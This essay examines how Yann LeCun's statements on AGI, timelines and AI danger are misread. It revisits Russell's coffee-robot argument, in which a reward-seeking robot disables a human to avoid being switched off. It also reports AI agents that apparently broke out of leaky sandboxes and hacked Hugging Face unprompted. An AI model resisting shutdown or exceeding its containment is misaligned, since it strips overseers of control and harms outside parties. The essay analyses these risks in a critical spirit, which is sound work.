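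The article itself, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025), is more careful. It quotes the sentence in full and explains LeCun's examples, such as the calculator that beats people at arithmetic. Sullivan also gives the counterargument that people can be worse than a calculator at arithmetic and still be generalists, especially compared with a machine that can do nothing else, and reports that LeCun thinks human-level AI would need richer training data and a different architecture. But he presents the subject as the idea that the industry should pursue "more modest and achievable tasks", and never mentions that LeCun expects machines to surpass people. Two months later, LeCun co-authored a paper calling for the field to aim for superhuman performance.

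On the podcast, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and the plan to reach superintelligence by training ever larger LLMs "bullshit". He was objecting to a name in the first remark and a method in the second, but someone who remembered only the insult could easily conclude that he thinks the goal itself is bullshit. His hosts still used the term AGI in the episode's description, which carried the title "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI".

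Readers can mistake LeCun's objection for denial even when they have the context. In August 2023 Chris Leong shared the closing slides of a talk LeCun had given at MIT. Leong (2023), in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, pointed out that LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI, yet also says machines will surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent. Both claims were in one sentence, but a commenter was still surprised that LeCun thought AGI was impossible, and objected that people are proof that a machine could learn anything, if not everything. LeCun would dispute the "anything", but he agrees that a machine can have the abilities people have.

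### How far his wording is to blame

Leong made the best case for these readers in the same post, where he said that what LeCun predicts would meet most people's definition of AGI. It would certainly meet Sullivan's, which is AI as smart as human beings at a wide array of tasks, and it would also meet Hassabis's. So LeCun believes that AGI in the ordinary sense is coming, even though he tells people that there is no such thing.

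If a zoologist said that there is no such thing as a koala bear, because koalas are marsupials, the zoologist would be right, but some listeners would think that the animal doesn't exist. LeCun's objection to the term AGI is even easier to misunderstand, because most people have seen a koala and nobody has seen a human-level machine. Many experts also doubt that anyone will build one, so listeners can plausibly assume that LeCun does too.

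LeCun is also inconsistent about the term AGI. On the same podcast, he called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". If the term made no sense at all, their forecast would be meaningless, but he was treating AGI as a real thing that they expect too soon.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that objecting to the term is mere semantics. They answer that semantics matter a great deal when a field is choosing its goal, because a researcher who thinks human intelligence is general may settle for imitating it. That is a reasonable argument to have with other researchers, but it doesn't justify telling journalists "there is no such thing as AGI", because they will quote the line without the explanation about optic nerves. OODA Loop excerpted the opening of an April 2024 article in which LeCun, described as a "notable sceptic", said exactly that. His prediction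 that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence came near the end of the full article in The Next Web, where fewer people would have seen it.

His milder wording is less likely to be heard as denial. In Paris he said only that "we don't like the term AGI" and that it was "kind of a misnomer", then described what he wanted to build. Kenny Easwaran, commenting under the Language Log transcript, understood Meta's researchers to think that AGI is not a meaningful concept and, separately, that current directions of development won't produce machines as powerful as people. Easwaran did not conclude that LeCun's team thought such machines were impossible.

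## How his views on timing and danger are misread

LeCun has often estimated when human-level AI will arrive, and his estimates are inconsistent. He has also spent years ridiculing people who fear it. Both habits can make him sound as if he doesn't expect it at all.

### His changing estimates

In 2017, as Castellanos reported, LeCun thought that machines as intelligent as people were decades away. In June 2023 he said there was "no question" that machines would outsmart people, but not for many years. In January 2024 he told TIME that the field was "still very far from that", but did not say how many years it would take.

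The Wall Street Journal's October 2024 profile of LeCun again reported a timeline of decades. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. LeCun responded that AI this capable "could easily take decades", in the reporter's wording, according to the long extract in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

He sounded more optimistic on a panel at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg Center. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reports him saying that AGI was still several years away, but not decades or centuries. The article probably dates from the winter of 2024–25, since it describes o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, as the company's latest model.

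"Could easily take decades" and "several years" are hard to reconcile so close together. He may have meant the first as a warning about how long it could take and the second as his best guess. Both are paraphrases, so some of the difference may come from the reporters. Either way, 3,000 days is a little over eight years, which most people would call several, so LeCun's estimate at Johns Hopkins was close to the forecast he had dismissed in the Journal.

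LeCun's best-known forecast is about new AI architectures, not human-level AI. At Davos on 23 January 2025, he said that a "new brand or paradigm for AI architectures" would emerge within three to five years (about 2028 to 2030), according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Debating Technology* (2025). He meant systems that could predict the consequences of their actions and plan, and he thought they might make this the decade of robotics. Researchers would still have to develop the new method into human-level AI, and he didn't say how long that would take.

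In 2026 LeCun has mostly avoided giving numbers. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Demis Hassabis considered today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AI, and that LeCun "went further" because he thought LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence and a completely different approach was needed. The phrase "went further" wrongly places both views on one scale from "not yet" to "never", when Hassabis was describing how far AI had come and LeCun was predicting that one method, LLMs, would fail.

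LeCun told Axios the same year that AI researchers have a long history of being too optimistic about "when machines will become more intelligent than humans". The trade publication Capacity, which quoted the remark, summarised his view as being that human-level AI is not coming any time soon, but added that he is no sceptic about AI's potential. In October he told an audience in Seoul that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that there is "a huge gap to fill" between understanding language and understanding the real world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) also reports that he wants Korean manufacturers to help fill that gap.

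Accurate quotations from LeCun can therefore mislead. Quoted alone, "decades" makes him look like a sceptic, and "several years" makes him look like a convert to the industry's view. Overall, his estimates have become shorter. Decades from 2017 means 2037 at the earliest, while several years from the winter of 2024–25 means roughly 2030. He still expects a longer wait than Altman does, and doesn't seem sure how much longer. He would not estimate when machines will match people if he thought they never could.

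### Why he isn't afraid of machines smarter than people

The argument that AI could end humanity depends on two premises, that people will build superhuman AI and that it will escape their control or try to dominate them. LeCun accepts the first premise but rejects the second. People who know only that he isn't worried may assume he rejects the first, because that is the simplest reason not to worry.

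His main argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He told TIME in 2024 that people have this drive because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever but solitary, so they have no use for it. He gave himself as an example of someone who is good at solving problems but has no desire to be anyone's boss. When the interviewer pointed out that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species, LeCun replied that AI systems, "as smart as they might be, will be subservient to us", because people will set the systems' goals.

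In his "apex species" post, he compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than the politician but still take orders. The comparison would be pointless if he thought AI would always be less intelligent than its users.

The orangutan is an unfortunate example. People have driven orangutans towards extinction without any particular wish to dominate them, largely by clearing forests for timber and farmland. A superhuman AI might likewise harm people while pursuing something else.

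LeCun's second argument is that engineers can build constraints into AI. He told TIME in 2023 that designing guardrails is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people", and so not as hard as others make out. In Seoul he connected this to world models, asking, according to Nam, how anyone could make sure a system acts safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions. The guardrails in objective-driven AI depend on such predictions. The comparison with laws is less reassuring, because people often find loopholes in laws, and a machine smarter than the people who wrote its rules might find more.

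He also expects AI to become safe the way jet aircraft did. In the same 2023 interview, he said it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and put a thousand people on board without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and TIME added an editor's note pointing out that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn from those crashes because other people survived to study them, whereas people who worry about extinction fear a first AI accident that leaves nobody to learn from it.

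LeCun told TIME in 2024 that if someone deliberately built a domineering AI, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, as police do with criminals. The interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on force, which defenders would not have if AI were freely available. LeCun answered that many Americans already own powerful weapons, and that he considered this a bigger danger to North Americans than AI, but this doesn't explain why the good AIs would win.

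One of his remarks implies that superhuman AI might never be built. In Paris in 2023 he said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", as Taylor reported. On this view, people might decide not to build a superhuman machine even though they could.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The main reply to LeCun is that an AI could be dangerous without a drive to dominate. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them as a means to whatever it was built to do. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

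Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the argument to LeCun in a public online debate in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell argued that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. In the passage the French newsletter Parlons Futur reproduces, he stressed that the robot has "no built-in survival instinct" and called his point "a simple mathematical observation".

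Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, and the human will switch it off before it does so with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human first. Disabling the human therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever *p* is above zero.

Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and he did. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the conversation. LeCun thought the scenario belonged in a fantasy world where people could design super-intelligent machines but would give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave several reasons not to worry:

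- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Its designers would put safeguards into its objective.
- They would also keep a way to add new safeguards when it behaved badly.
- The machine would still be physically vulnerable.
- People could build a second AI specifically to stop it.

The safeguards solve Russell's example as stated. If disabling a human carries a penalty *c*, that plan is worth only 1 − *c*, and the robot will leave the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. But designers can penalise only the actions they anticipate. The robot could also lock the door, hide or lie about what it is doing, and each would protect its reward just as well. Adding safeguards later works only if the robot lets people do it, and a robot that pursues only its original reward has a reason to stop them. A machine that runs a power grid also never finishes its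 task, unlike one that fetches a coffee.

Russell and LeCun disagree about how hard it is to specify safe objectives and how competent the people specifying them will be. Both were discussing machines far more capable than people, and neither suggested that such machines were impossible.

Recent events have made LeCun's confidence in designers harder to share. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents and considered them "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents.

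His explanation fits Russell's argument rather well. Agents that were only doing what someone had asked broke into another organisation's systems, with no wish to dominate anybody. LeCun may be right that better sandboxes would have stopped them. But he argued in 2019 that only foolish designers would leave out proper safeguards, and he now says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he's right about the labs, it's optimistic to assume that the designers of superhuman AI will get the safeguards right.

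He could reply that these agents are built on LLMs, which he wants to replace partly because, as he said at Digital Watch's Davos session, they are "not very controllable". That would be a good reason to prefer his design if it works, but it gives no assurance about the systems companies are building in the meantime.

### "Complete B.S." and the house cat

A Slashdot headline combined two of LeCun's dismissive remarks from a Wall Street Journal profile. The first, "complete B.S.," was his answer when the Journal's reporter asked whether AI would soon become powerful enough to be a hazard.

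The technology site TechSpot left out "soon" and described the question as whether AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity. A "no" to that question could mean either that AI will never be that smart or that a smart AI would not be a threat. The rest of the profile resolves the ambiguity, because LeCun was betting that a fundamentally different kind of AI would put researchers on the path to human-level intelligence. TechSpot understood this and told its readers that he "isn't totally against the idea of an AGI".

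The second put-down came from a post on X. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote about the urgent need to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something that could outthink a house cat. As in his turbojet argument, he was describing the state of research in 2024 and saying which job should come first.

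LeCun likes comparing AI to a cat because a cat has abilities he thinks LLMs lack, such as a mental model of the physical world. The comparison is also funny, so people repeat it without his argument about the order of work. Someone who hears only that AI is dumber than a cat could easily suppose that LeCun thinks it always will be.

A reasonable objection to his order of work is that if the design arrives suddenly, or a company rushes to sell it, people may have little time left to make it safe. Bengio told the Journal that he hoped LeCun was right, but that governments needed to be involved because competition and the profit motive alone would not protect the public.

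### What he does call impossible

In the spring of 2023, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. Readers who discussed the exchange at the time quoted LeCun as writing that the "hard takeoff scenario" was "utterly impossible".

He has expressed the same view in interviews. In 2024 he told TIME that nobody was going to switch on a gigantic computer and see it take over the world the next minute, which he called "the preposterous scenario." According to 박, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superpowered AI could not suddenly appear and rule humanity.

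LeCun denies that superhuman AI will arrive suddenly. He thinks people will reach it step by step and have time to correct mistakes on the way. He is too confident about this. A take-off that lasted six months would be gradual compared with one that lasted a minute, but it would still leave no time for the decades of testing that made airliners safe.

### His remarks in October 2026

On 1 October, Fortune published Forlini's interview under a headline that attributed "zero concerns" about human extinction to LeCun. In the article, "zero concerns" refers to the rogue agents, and LeCun says he isn't worried "at all" about extinction. This difference hardly changes his position on danger, and neither phrase is about whether superhuman AI is possible. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded", and said that AI executives who warn of extinction are terrifying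 the public.

He has long opposed proposals to slow AI down. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued against a six-month pause in a conversation published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In Seoul he again rejected a slowdown, and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Here, as in his turbojet comparison, he assumes that engineers will succeed, though his opposition could easily be taken to mean that he sees nothing powerful enough to slow down for.

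According to 박, LeCun also said in Seoul that AI taking over the world was just science fiction, and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. The argument about current AI will no longer hold if AI becomes as capable as he predicts, and his case will then depend entirely on the claim that people can keep smarter machines under control.

LeCun applied the phrase "science fiction" to an AI takeover, and he still expects superintelligent machines. The phrase is especially easy to misread because eight days earlier Michael I. Jordan, an eminent pioneer of machine learning, had called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan also complained that far-fetched talk about superintelligence had come to dominate public debate. His view is much closer to the one people attribute to LeCun,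 although even Jordan declined to call the concept absurd.
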